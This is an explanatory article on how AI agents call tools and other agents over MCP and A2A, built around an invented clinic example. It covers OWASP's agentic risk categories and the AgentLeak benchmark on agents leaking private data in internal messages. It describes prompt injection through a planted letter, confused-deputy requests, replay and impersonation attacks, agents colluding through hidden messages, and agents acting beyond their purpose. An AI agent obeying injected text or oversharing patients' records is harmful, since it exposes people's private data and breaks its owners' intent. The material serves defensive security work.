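# Insecure communication between AI agents and policy checks on their outbound calls

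## How do AI agents call tools and other agents?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The model only produces text, so to book a flight, change a database entry or send an email, it writes out the action and the surrounding software runs it. A tool is any function that this software offers to the model, such as a search or a database query. A tool call is the model's request to run a chosen tool with specific inputs.

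Agents also delegate work to one another. In delegation, a person or agent gives another agent a task and some authority to carry it out. An agent that splits a task and delegates the parts is an orchestrator. An outbound call is any request that an agent sends to a tool, a service or another agent. This includes a query to a local database and a message to another company's agent.

Developers used to hand-code each connection between an agent and a tool or another agent. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that engineers in supply chain and financial services found that agents from different frameworks needed custom code for every pairing. Two open standards now replace much of this custom code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data sources, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find one another and exchange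 tasks.

MCP and A2A are both in wide use. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes MCP as the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. The MCP maintainers' release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), puts monthly downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. More than 150 organisations back the protocol, and Huawei uses it to connect Celia, the assistant in its operating system, with the agents inside apps. In August 2026 A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. Businesses want such standards so that they can mix agents and tools from different providers without building each connection themselves, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

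### One request at an invented clinic

In this invented example, a clinic receptionist needs an insurer's approval for a patient's knee scan before Thursday. She types the request into the clinic's coordinator agent, an orchestrator. The coordinator cannot open medical charts or write to anyone outside the clinic, but a records agent can open charts and a messaging agent can write to other organisations. The insurer runs its own agent, built by people the clinic has never met.

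In the table, a token is a string of characters that proves to the receiver who is calling.

| Step | Text | Data | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receptionist to coordinator | "Get Maria Lind's knee scan approved before Thursday" | Name, deadline | The receptionist's login |
| 2. Coordinator to records agent | A request for whatever supports the scan | Name, date of birth | A token that identifies the coordinator |
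| 3. Records agent to chart database | The name of a tool and its inputs | Patient number | The records agent's own key, which opens every chart |
| 4. Database to records agent, then to coordinator | Doctors' notes and a letter from an outside physiotherapist | Referral, diagnosis, past treatment, a prescription for depression | None; the results answer steps 2 and 3 |
| 5. Coordinator to messaging agent | An instruction to seek approval | Policy number and whatever the coordinator copies from the chart | The coordinator's token |
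| 6. Messaging agent to insurer's agent | The approval request, newly worded | Whatever the messaging agent passes on | A token that the insurer issued to the clinic |
| 7. Insurer's agent to messaging agent, then to coordinator | A question about the physiotherapy, later a decision | Approval number | None; the results answer steps 5 and 6 |

The receptionist wrote one sentence, which led to four outbound calls, at steps 2, 3, 5 and 6. A language model composed all four. Her login went no further than step 1. The database at step 3 received a valid request from the records agent, but the request contained nothing about her or why anyone wanted the chart. The records agent also requested the medication list, which included a prescription for depression that nobody had asked for. From step 4 onward, the prescription is in the coordinator's working text, next to a letter that someone outside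 the clinic wrote.

### How MCP connects an agent to a tool

Step 3 is an MCP call. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides an MCP connection into three parts. The host is the application that contains the agent, here the records agent's program. The host runs clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. A server is the program that offers the tools, here a thin layer in front of the chart database.

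The exchange normally begins when the client sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns a list in which each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, a formal statement of the inputs it accepts. The host puts this list into the text that the model reads, and the model picks a tool on the strength of the descriptions and the user's request. The specification's chapter on the subject, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), has a term for this design: "model-controlled". The client then sends the model's choice to the server as a `tools/call` request. At the clinic its core might look like this:

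```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_chart",
    "arguments": {
      "patient_id": "4471",
      "sections": ["referrals", "treatment", "medication"]
    }
  }
}
```

The server runs the query and returns the result, and the client passes it to the model, which chooses the next action. Errors are returned the same way, so if the model has written a date in the wrong format, it can use the server's error message to correct the input and try again.

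Under MCP's design, the host keeps the full conversation, and a server should receive only the context it needs. This keeps the chart server from reading what the receptionist typed, but the model writes the inputs to each call and can copy far more into a field than the tool requires. The specification recommends that applications show users the inputs before a call is sent, to catch malicious or accidental leaks, and that a person should always be able to refuse a call. Both are "should" rules, which in internet standards means that a developer with good reason may depart from them. Both safeguards also depend on somebody watching. If an agent makes four calls in a few seconds while the receptionist answers the phone, she has little chance to refuse any of them.

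The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026, and its main change is the removal of sessions. In earlier versions, client and server began with a handshake that started a session, and later requests belonged to that session. Now each request is self-contained and carries its own protocol version, client identity and capabilities. The tool's name also appears in a header, so a gateway (a shared service through which an organisation routes its calls) can act on it without reading the request body. The same release tightened the rules on authorization. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, concluded that every call needs inspection, because a check at the start of a session no longer covers the calls that follow.

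Without sessions, a server that has to remember something between calls returns an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, and the model passes it back as ordinary text in later calls. The specification advises servers that authenticate their callers to check the caller's permission each time, and not to treat the identifier as proof of permission. Otherwise, anyone who learns the identifier can use it.

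### How A2A connects one agent to another

The clinic uses A2A for steps 2, 5 and 6, which run from agent to agent. Version 1.0, the first stable version, came out in March 2026 and is still the version vendors build for. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* list it as the supported version in a release of 2 November 2026.

According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), A2A standardises four things. An agent card is a document in which an agent states its address, skills and authentication requirements. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state. A message is one turn of communication between two agents, and an artifact is an output of a task.

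At step 6, the messaging agent fetches the insurer's agent card from a fixed path on the insurer's web domain. The card lists the kind of credential the insurer's agent accepts. The messaging agent obtains that credential separately, for instance from the insurer's login service. It attaches the credential to every later request, as the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* prescribes. It then sends a message, whose parts can hold text, files or structured data. The insurer's agent opens a task and reports its state as "working", then as "input required", because it needs the dates of the physiotherapy. The messaging agent supplies them under the same task identifier. The task ends as "completed", with an artifact that holds the approval number.

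The insurer's agent must authenticate each of these requests and check what the caller may do. The insurer defines these permissions, since A2A leaves the authorization model to each agent's owner.

A card is an agent's description of itself. Its publisher may sign it, and a client can verify the signature to confirm who published the card and that nobody has altered it since. A signature cannot show that the description is true. The wording matters because a routing agent reads the skills on a card when it decides where to send a job. Ghumare compares the example prompts on a card to product copy.

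A2A also treats the remote agent as opaque. The caller gets a card, a task identifier and a series of states, but cannot see the other agent's tools, memory or plans. The clinic therefore cannot tell from the protocol whether the insurer's agent keeps the diagnosis or passes it to a third company's agent. An agent that lacks permission for an action can set its task to "auth required", which leaves the client to obtain the permission. The client can in turn pass the request back to its own client. The specification recommends that the credential then go directly to the agent that needs it. A credential sent inside the messages may be exposed to every agent along the chain.

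The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents, because tools have structured inputs and mostly predictable behaviour, while agents plan, keep state over long exchanges and are harder to predict. Many systems need both. The clinic's records agent, for example, receives its task over A2A and reads the chart over MCP. The division is not firm, since the project allows that an agent might offer some of its skills as MCP tools. A caller would then see what looks like a simple function but has a language model behind it.

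### Why these calls differ from ordinary program calls

In an ordinary program, the programmer decides in advance which functions run, when they run and which fields they receive. Unless the programmer made a mistake, the program stores or displays a doctor's note no matter what it contains. In an agent, a language model chooses the next call based on one long text. At the clinic, that text contains the developer's instructions, the receptionist's request, the tool descriptions, the physiotherapist's letter and the insurer's reply, one after another.

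According to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), language models have no underlying distinction between data and instructions. A model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one, from all the text so far. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the NCSC as saying "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can add labels that mark some of the text as data, but the labels are more input to the same prediction.

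Each A2A message has a role, and the role "user" means only that the message went from the client to the remote agent. A message from the coordinator to the records agent has the role "user", as would a message from the receptionist, so the role doesn't distinguish between them.

Prompt injection is text that a model should treat as data but follows as an instruction. It is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the text never runs as a command. Language models have no such separate channel. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published in December 2025, concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. It argues that three current approaches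 (detecting injection attempts, training models to rank instructions above data, and marking the data for the model) all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reported that the NCSC considers these approaches "doomed to failure", which is stronger than the agency's own wording. The NCSC calls the field a vibrant area of research and doubts only that a complete fix will come. A method that stops most injections is still worth having, but designers cannot assume that it will stop every one.

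This is why it matters where text enters the system. A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parts of a system that should not automatically trust each other. At the clinic, one obvious boundary lies between the messaging agent and the insurer's agent, and a less obvious one lies between the chart database and the records agent. The clinic owns both the database and the records agent, but the chart contains the outside physiotherapist's letter, so text from outside the clinic reaches the model through a source that everyone at the clinic trusts.

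The NCSC suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component tricked into using its own authority for someone else. For instance, the insurer's agent has no access to the chart database. Suppose its reply contains a request for the patient's complete history, and the coordinator treats this as part of the job. The coordinator sends a request to the records agent, the records agent uses its own key, and the insurer receives a chart it could not have opened itself. Every credential was genuine, but authentication established only who made each call, not whose purpose the call served.

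If a model can always be confused, it matters a great deal what the model can access. Least privilege is the rule that each component gets only the access its task needs. The records agent breaks this rule at step 3, because its key opens every chart in the clinic when the task concerns one patient's knee. A narrower key would not make the model harder to trick, but an attacker who tricked it could open fewer charts. The restriction also has to be somewhere the model cannot change it. *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (Hylak, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for a personal email assistant, in which the model requests emails and code outside its control adds a filter that limits the search to the user's own.

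### Data going out and instructions coming in

An outbound call can disclose data that should stay private, even without an attacker. For example, the coordinator might copy the whole chart into its request at step 5, and the insurer would learn about the prescription for depression. *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) traces such disclosures to overly broad permissions, mistakes in handling data and model hallucinations (made-up output). How much an agent should share also depends on who is asking and why. Hylak would let his agent tell his roommate's agent whether he had recently bought dish soap, but not what his most embarrassing purchase was, although the same list of orders answers both questions.

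The reply to a call can cause a different kind of harm if it contains an instruction that the agent should not follow. Huang and Habler list this separately, as message injection. For example, text in the insurer's reply might lead the coordinator to cancel the patient's Thursday appointment without any private data being leaked.

A safeguard against one of these failures may do nothing about the other. Software that strips diagnoses from outgoing messages would not have saved the appointment. A digital signature on the insurer's reply shows that the reply is genuine and unaltered, but the coordinator can still overshare in its next message. The signed reply could also contain a bad instruction, since the insurer's agent may have copied one from a document without detecting it. The two failures can also occur together. In the confused deputy example, the insurer's reply included a request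 for the full history, and the clinic's answer included the chart.

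## What do the OWASP categories for agents cover?

Security teams often sort failures like these with the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of risks that OWASP (2025) released on 9 December 2025. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write free guidance on software security. It is best known for its list of the main risks in web applications, and in 2023 it added one for applications built on language models. The agentic list covers programs that also plan and act. Its seventh category, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07), covers messages between agents.

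### How OWASP made the list

OWASP (2024) launched an Agentic Security Initiative in December 2024. From February 2025, its members published a catalogue of threats to agents, a guide to threat modelling and advice for developers. The top ten condenses this material. OWASP (2025) credited more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies in its press release, while the list's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, wrote of hundreds in their launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

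Contributors drafted the categories in public on GitHub. In the discussion of one proposal, OWASP's *Update ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication*, a reviewer asked how the category related to OWASP's older lists. The contributor added a mapping to them and an example in which one agent impersonates another. Later additions covered harmful instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent, and agents that collude through hidden messages. The contributor also cut an example about shared state to keep the text focused on communication.

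The list then went to a review board whose members included people from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. OWASP also consulted the NCSC, Airbus, JPMorgan and others, according to *Agentic Security*, a slide deck by Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's two leaders. The list reflects the considered opinion of many specialists, and OWASP's press release does not mention a count of attacks behind it.

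The table condenses the definitions in Sotiropoulos's slides. The last column gives the incident, if any, that the launch post names for each category.

| Category | What goes wrong | Incident named at launch |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text steers an agent towards someone else's aim | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | An agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q |
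| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | An agent acts with more authority than it should have | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, model or agent from outside brings harmful behaviour into the system | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | An agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False content in an agent's memory or working text shapes later decisions | Gemini memory attack |
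| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Poorly protected messages let an attacker forge, alter or resend them | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads from agent to agent and does more harm as it goes | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions because an agent sounds convincing | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Replit |

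### What ASI07 covers

Sotiropoulos defines ASI07 as exchanges between agents that lack encryption, authentication or semantic validation. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message, and authentication establishes who sent it. Semantic validation checks the meaning of a message, for instance whether a reply fits the question and is free of instructions that do not belong there. Without these protections, an attacker may be able to change a message, resend an old one or give the receiving agent a new goal. The training company SecureFlag also counts the blocking of messages by an attacker as part of ASI07.

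The developer Velida divides the threat into four layers in *Preventing Insecure Inter-Agent Communication in AI Agents*. The security vendor PointGuard AI divides it almost the same way in its glossary entry *OWASP ASI07*. The transport layer is the connection that carries a message. If the clinic reached the insurer over an unencrypted connection, somebody on the network between them could read the approval request or change its policy number. Routing and discovery determine which agent receives the message. A false entry in a directory of agents could lead the clinic's messaging agent to an impostor.

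The semantic layer is the meaning of the words. A request for "notes that support the scan" is much narrower than a request for "notes", so deleting four words changes what the records agent should fetch. Side channels are whatever an observer can learn without reading the message. Encryption hides the text of a message, but an observer may still see when it was sent, how long it is and where it went. If the messaging agent contacts a cancer centre an hour after a patient's visit, an observer can learn something about the patient from the timing alone.

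The typical attacks under ASI07 each exploit a missing check. A receiver that does not check the age of a message may accept an old one, which is called a replay attack. PointGuard AI gives the example of an old delegation message that restores access its sender has since lost. An agent with no minimum protocol version may agree to an older mode with weaker protection. An agent that does not verify agent cards may accept a copy of a real one.

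Agents can also interpret the same instruction differently. Velida calls this "semantics split-brain", and it leads to conflicting actions that each look legitimate. For example, if the coordinator asks for "the latest notes", the records agent might return only the notes from the last visit, while the messaging agent tells the insurer that the file is complete.

### The nine guidelines for ASI07

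OWASP gives nine guidelines for preventing these failures. Velida quotes them and explains how he would apply each to his own health-tracking application. The application has only one agent, so he imagines a version with three.

Three of the guidelines protect the connection. OWASP recommends end-to-end encryption between agents, with each agent using its own credential and proving its identity to the other. An agent should accept only the certificate it expects from its partner, and past messages should stay secret even if somebody later steals a key. OWASP also recommends that developers disable weak or outdated modes and specify which versions of MCP, A2A and similar protocols an agent accepts. A gateway can enforce both rules.

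A fixed list of accepted protocol versions has to be kept up to date. Velida's sample code accepts only the March 2025 version of MCP, so it would reject the July 2026 version until somebody updated the list. He notes that a real system would need to accept both old and new versions for a period. Otherwise, agents that had not yet switched would lose contact.

Three more guidelines protect the message itself. The sender should sign it, and the signature should cover the surrounding context as well as the content, so that nobody can move a genuine message into another conversation. To stop replays, each message should carry a single-use number and a timestamp tied to the task. Velida has his agents reject anything older than five minutes. This would suit a quick data query, but the clinic's insurer might take until the next morning to answer, so the limit has to depend on the task. Velida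 also points out that the receiver must store the numbers it has already seen, and that replays would get through if this store went down.

The remaining guideline on messages is to replace free text with a fixed format, which OWASP calls a typed contract. Each message names its intended recipient, and the receiver rejects any message that does not fit the format. Velida thinks this is probably the most useful of the nine in everyday development. His data agent would receive a type of data, a start date and an end date, so two agents would be unlikely to interpret the request differently.

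Protecting the meaning of a message is harder. OWASP asks developers to check messages for hidden or altered instructions and to compare a message's intent with the original request. Velida's sample code checks only that a reply contains the expected type of data and is not suspiciously long, and he lists the search for hidden instructions as missing. Developers could add a scanner, but the NCSC says such detection methods cannot fully stop prompt injection. OWASP acknowledges part of the problem in its guideline on typed contracts, which calls differences in how agents interpret messages "an inherent challenge".

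Two guidelines cover how agents choose which other agents to work with. OWASP wants agents to authenticate discovery messages, and operators to control who can write to a directory of agents. It would also require registries that attest to each agent's identity and origin, signed agent cards, and repeated verification. This is stricter than A2A, which makes signing a card optional. In Velida's design, only an administrator can register an agent, the company's build system signs the cards, and the orchestrator rechecks them every five minutes. He acknowledges that the design assumes one organisation runs all the agents. The clinic and the insurer have no common administrator, so they would need an outside authority that both trust.

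The last guideline limits what an observer can infer from traffic. Agents can pad their messages to a fixed size, spread them out and avoid regular schedules. Velida's version pads requests to eight kilobytes and delays each by a random 50 to 150 milliseconds. He doubts this is worth the trouble for a small project and admits that statistical analysis of many requests could still reveal a pattern. He takes the risk more seriously for health, finance and law.

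### Where ASI07 stops

In step 6 of the clinic example, the messaging agent sends the approval request to the insurer's agent. This call can fail in ways that fall under seven of the ten categories.

| What goes wrong at step 6 | Category | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody on the network changes the policy number, and the insurer's agent accepts the request | ASI07 | The message changed between the two agents |
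| The insurer's agent treats a copy of last month's request as new | ASI07 | The receiver did not check the message's age |
| A planted line in the physiotherapist's letter makes the coordinator seek approval for a different treatment | ASI01 | Outside text changed the agent's aim, and the message arrived as sent |
| After a vague instruction, the messaging agent sends the request to every insurer it knows | ASI02 | The agent misused a tool that it was allowed to use |
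| The messaging agent attaches the records agent's key, left over from an earlier task | ASI03 | An agent held a credential that it should not have had |
| An update to the clinic's A2A software copies each request to the software's maker | ASI04 | The fault arrived with an outside component |
| Because of a false entry in its memory, the coordinator adds the full chart to every request | ASI06 | Stored content shaped a later call |
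| The insurer's agent wrongly reports that the policy has expired, the coordinator cancels the scan, and the messaging agent bills the patient | ASI08 | One error spread through several agents |

Velida distinguishes ASI07, which covers messages in transit, from ASI03, which covers the misuse of credentials and permissions, and ASI06, which covers stored knowledge. In most cases it is enough to ask whether the message that arrived is the one the right agent sent. If it is, the fault probably falls outside ASI07.

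Semantic validation complicates this test. For example, a genuine reply from the insurer's agent might contain a harmful instruction. Sotiropoulos includes the output of other agents among the places where attackers hide new goals, which makes this a case of ASI01. But the receiver might have caught the instruction by checking the meaning of the message, and the lack of such a check falls under ASI07, so both labels are correct.

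Impersonation is even harder to classify. Sotiropoulos mentions impersonation between agents under ASI03, and impersonated tools and unverified agent cards under ASI04. His example for ASI07 is a fake agent with a copied description. If the clinic's messaging agent sent Maria Lind's diagnosis to an impostor with a copied card, an investigator could file the case under any of the three categories.

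Oversharing without an attacker does not fit ASI07. If the coordinator copied the whole chart at step 5, every message could still be encrypted, signed and correctly addressed. The nearest agentic category is ASI02, tool misuse, because TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes ambiguous prompts and excessive privileges among its causes. The 2025 list for language-model applications has a closer match, Sensitive Information Disclosure. Typed contracts, one of the nine guidelines for ASI07, could help, but only if the designer leaves out the fields that the insurer does not need.

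### How well do incidents support ASI07?

In the launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten categories "are not theoretical risks". They name incidents for six of them, but not for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09. For ASI07, they write that forged messages "misdirected entire clusters" of agents, but they give no system, date or victim. A month later, Sotiropoulos's slides illustrated ASI07 with an invented attack.

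Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* compares the 2025 and 2026 editions of OWASP's survey of the field. The 2025 edition catalogued plausible threats, while the 2026 edition, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, has published vulnerabilities, vendors' warnings and breach reports for "nearly every category of agentic risk". The article does not identify the exceptions. The cases it recounts involve compromised software packages, a malicious MCP server, flaws in coding tools and Replit's deleted database. None depended on a forged or altered message between agents, so the article names no incident for ASI07.

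The security company Zenity hosted a discussion with the survey's authors. Its announcement, *AMA Webinar*, called most agentic risks in 2025 "still hypothetical". That is hard to reconcile with the launch post from December 2025, which named incidents for six categories. The launch post was right about those six, but for ASI07, "hypothetical" is closer to the public record that OWASP offered at the time.

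The lack of a named case may partly reflect where people have looked. Coding agents make up 28 of the 53 projects that OWASP tracks, and they account for most of the new data on attacks. They constantly download packages and run tools, which exposes them to ASI04 and ASI05. A system with only one agent, like Velida's, has no messages between agents to attack. A company that found a forged message on its internal network might also never disclose it. The risk could therefore be larger than the record suggests, but OWASP's named incidents are little help in deciding how much a company should spend on it.

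### A shared vocabulary with overlapping categories

Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and a member of the review board, argues in OWASP's press release that the list creates "a shared language of the major risks" and so makes it easier for companies to work together. Many of the other endorsements in the release also come from companies that sell security for agents and benefit when customers worry about these risks. His argument is still a good one, because if a clinic asks a supplier how it handles ASI07, both can look up the same definition instead of relying on the supplier's own terms.

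Other organisations have begun to use the categories. FINOS, the finance industry's open-source foundation, refers to six of them, including ASI07, in its guidance on governing AI (FINOS, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). A public index, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, maps more than 7,000 entries to the OWASP lists.

The overlap between categories is a drawback for that kind of index. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories, according to Help Net Security, so a single planted sentence can fall under several of them. The vendor Fidelis Security finds that ASI03, ASI05 and ASI10 all involve credential handling, and that ASI01, ASI02, ASI07 and ASI08 all call for limiting how much one bad decision can affect. It regards this overlap as good news because work on these two problems covers much of the list.

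The overlap matters little in a design review, where an engineer could find the unverified agent card under ASI04 or ASI07, as long as somebody fixes it. It matters a great deal in statistics, because two people who label the same impersonation differently will report different totals, and a rise in ASI07 cases could come from a change in labelling habits.

### What OWASP has added since

OWASP has since used incident data more directly in its list for language-model applications. The 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) presented that September, weighs the community's ranking against thousands of real incidents. Excessive Agency, in which an application gives a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs, rose from sixth place to third. The clinic's records agent, with its key to every chart, is an example. Bargury says that expert judgement and the incident record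 agree most clearly on this risk.

This makes least privilege a more reliable protection for outbound calls than most of those under ASI07. Narrow access helps whether the harmful instruction came from a forged message, a genuine reply or a letter in the chart. Steve Wilson, who founded the language-model list, recommends that designers assume an AI system will sometimes fail or be fooled, and put enforceable limits on what it can access, decide and do. In the same announcement, OWASP took over the Agent Control Standard, a specification for applying such limits while an agent runs.

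OWASP has also connected its categories to rules that companies can be audited against. Its *Agentic AI Security Initiative* lists a crosswalk, or table of correspondences, between the agentic top ten and AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. A developer concerned about ASI07 can use the crosswalk to find the related AIUC-1 requirements, and a customer can start from a requirement and find the risks it addresses. A match means only that a requirement and a category concern the same problem, so the customer still has to ask how the auditor tested the control and whether the test included messages from agents outside the supplier's company.

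## How does private data leak when agents share work?

Agents can overshare private data without any attacker, and checking the system's final answers can miss it. Suppose the insurer's agent asks the clinic when Maria Lind's physiotherapy took place. The messaging agent needs only the first and last dates of treatment to answer, but the coordinator sends it her whole chart. The messaging agent then sends the insurer only the two dates. Anyone who checks that answer will find nothing wrong with it, even though the agent that writes to outside organisations now has Maria's prescription for depression.

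*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reports the same pattern from an audit of real healthcare systems. A scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that leaked no private data, but its message to a second agent contained the patient's complete medical record.

Such a message breaks the rule of data minimisation, under which agents share only the data that a task needs, even inside one system. In ordinary software, a programmer can follow the rule by building a form with only two date fields. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists three reasons why this is harder with agents. First, a person or program has to work out which data a request in ordinary language requires. Second, data that a model read for one step can carry over into the next. Third, it is hard to limit an agent's access when nobody knows in advance what the task will need.

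El Yagoubi and colleagues reviewed five common frameworks for building agents and found that they largely lacked privacy protection for internal messages. In CrewAI, for example, the messages between agents carry the full context of the task.

### Seven channels and a test for a leak

El Yagoubi and colleagues built a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, to measure this kind of leak. They distinguish seven channels through which data can spread.

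| Channel | What it contains | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| C1 Final output | What the user sees | The coordinator's answer to the receptionist |
| C2 Messages between agents | Delegated tasks and replies | The coordinator's message to the messaging agent |
| C3 Tool inputs | What an agent sends to a tool | The records agent's query to the chart database |
| C4 Tool outputs | What the tool returns | The chart |
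| C5 Shared memory | What agents store for later use | A note about Maria Lind that any of the agents can read |
| C6 Logs | The software's record of each step | A file that the clinic's technicians use to find faults |
| C7 Artifacts | Files and stored records | A saved copy of the approval request |

They then turn data minimisation into a test that a program can run. A leak has occurred if

$$\exists v_i \in (V \setminus A),\ \exists C_j \in C : \mathrm{sim}(v_i, \mathrm{content}(C_j)) > \tau$$

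The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one", and V \ A means everything in V that is not in A. In words, at least one sensitive field that the task does not need appears in at least one channel.

| Symbol | Meaning | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| V | The vault, which holds every sensitive field | All the fields in Maria Lind's chart |
| A | The allowed set, the fields that the task needs | The first and last dates of physiotherapy |
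| v<sub>i</sub> | One sensitive field outside the allowed set | The prescription for depression |
| C | The set of seven channels | C1 to C7 |
| C<sub>j</sub> | One of the channels | C2, the message to the messaging agent |
| sim | A score for how closely a channel's text matches the field | High, even if the message says only "takes an antidepressant" |
| τ | The score above which a match counts as a leak | 0.72 |

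Agents often paraphrase, so the score has to capture meaning. El Yagoubi and colleagues search first for unique marker strings they planted in the data, then for known formats such as social security numbers. A language model then judges whether the remaining text conveys a protected fact. Of the 226 leaks they sorted by type, 184 were paraphrases that the two searches missed.

### Cleaner answers, more exposure

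The benchmark has 1,000 invented scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In the median scenario, the vault holds 29 fields and the task needs three of them. Two experts in the relevant domain decided which fields each task needs. Half of the scenarios involve no attack.

El Yagoubi and colleagues ran every scenario on five models: Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. After excluding 21 failed runs, they had 4,979 traces, or complete records of a run. Each trace covers the same task twice, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. They measured only C1, C2 and C5 at this scale.

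| Where a leak occurred | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output (C1) | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents (C2) | Does not apply | 68.8% |
| Shared memory (C5) | Does not apply | 46.7% |
| Any of these channels | 43.2% | 68.9% |

With two agents, fewer final answers contained a needless field, but total exposure grew because the agents also wrote messages and stored notes. Out of 100 tasks, a single agent would leak in about 43 answers. Two agents would leak in about 27 answers, and in another 42 tasks they would leak only in a message or the memory. That makes 69 tasks with a leak, and an auditor who read only the final answers would miss about three in five of them. The paper's statement that such audits "miss 41.7% of violations" understates the problem, because 41.7% is the share of all runs, including those without any leak.

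It is less clear why the answers improved. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that dividing the work takes pressure off the final answer. They also acknowledge that the coordinator received a more structured task description, which might have made its answers shorter. They did not give single agents the same description, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

The comparison of totals also somewhat favours the single agent, because a single agent also sends data to tools and writes logs, and the full-scale runs did not measure those channels. In a smaller test with 100 scenarios per model, agents put unnecessary sensitive data into tool inputs in 62% to 86% of cases, and logs leaked more often than tool inputs.

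All five models leaked private data more often in messages between agents than in answers, though the rates varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of answers and 28.1% of messages, while Mistral Large leaked in 47.5% and 96.2%. Healthcare had the highest rate of hidden leaks, with data leaking through an internal channel but not the answer in 62.4% of runs.

### How much of this exposure is harmful?

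The test records a leak whenever the messaging agent receives the whole chart, even if the agent never uses it and nobody outside the clinic learns anything. The published rates count only whether a run leaked at least one field, so passing on one needless date of birth counts the same as passing on a full psychiatric history. The 68.8% figure therefore measures how often runs broke the rules, and is a poor guide to how many patients would be harmed.

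The paper's definition of a leak is also unclear. Its formula exempts fields in the allowed set, consistent with its point that a scheduling agent needs a patient's name, but its table of definitions treats all vault data as unauthorised in internal channels. Under the table's definition, the coordinator would leak data by sending the two physiotherapy dates, even though the messaging agent needs them to answer. If the measurements used this stricter definition, some of the 68.8% would come from agents doing exactly what the task required.

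In separate tests of four frameworks without attacks, only 28% to 35% of runs leaked through messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the higher figure in the main experiment to its attack scenarios, but messages leaked in 69.3% of that experiment's runs without an attack and in 66.3% of those with a strong one, so the gap remains unexplained. These figures do support their broader point that agents overshare without any attacker, but a system's true rate could be half the headline figure, depending on the tasks and the set-up.

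The paper answers the objection about harm with data protection law. It distinguishes between breaking a sharing rule, raising the risk of a breach, and an actual breach, in which data reaches someone who should not have it. It claims to measure only the first, along with conditions that lead to the second. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to limit personal data to what a purpose needs and to design their systems accordingly. The US health privacy law HIPAA has a "minimum necessary" standard, and Quebec's Law 25 has similar requirements. Under a strict reading, a needless internal copy may break these laws even if no outsider sees it. The paper states that it is not legal advice and that the legal status of messages between agents remains unsettled.

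Their argument about risk is convincing for the clinic. The messaging agent is the one that talks to outsiders, so one careless reply, or an instruction hidden in an insurer's message, could expose any data the agent holds. An unneeded copy of that data in a well-guarded archive would matter less. A clinic that wants to use these results should check which of its agents hold data they don't need, and whom those agents can contact.

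### What the defences cost

El Yagoubi and colleagues tested several defences on a separate set of tasks that involved no attacks. The table gives the share of runs that leaked. LlamaGuard and PromptGuard are Meta's filters for language-model applications.

| Defence | Final output | Internal channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| An instruction to protect privacy | 19% | 29% |
| Separate roles for the agents | 22% | 28% |
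| A filter that cleans the final output | 1% | 31% |
| LlamaGuard | 6% | 30% |
| PromptGuard | 8% | 29% |

The filters protect the answer but do almost nothing for the messages, which they never see. In this set, answers leaked more often than internal channels even without a defence, the reverse of the main result. The set uses tasks chosen to call for more disclosure, so which channel leaks more depends on the task.

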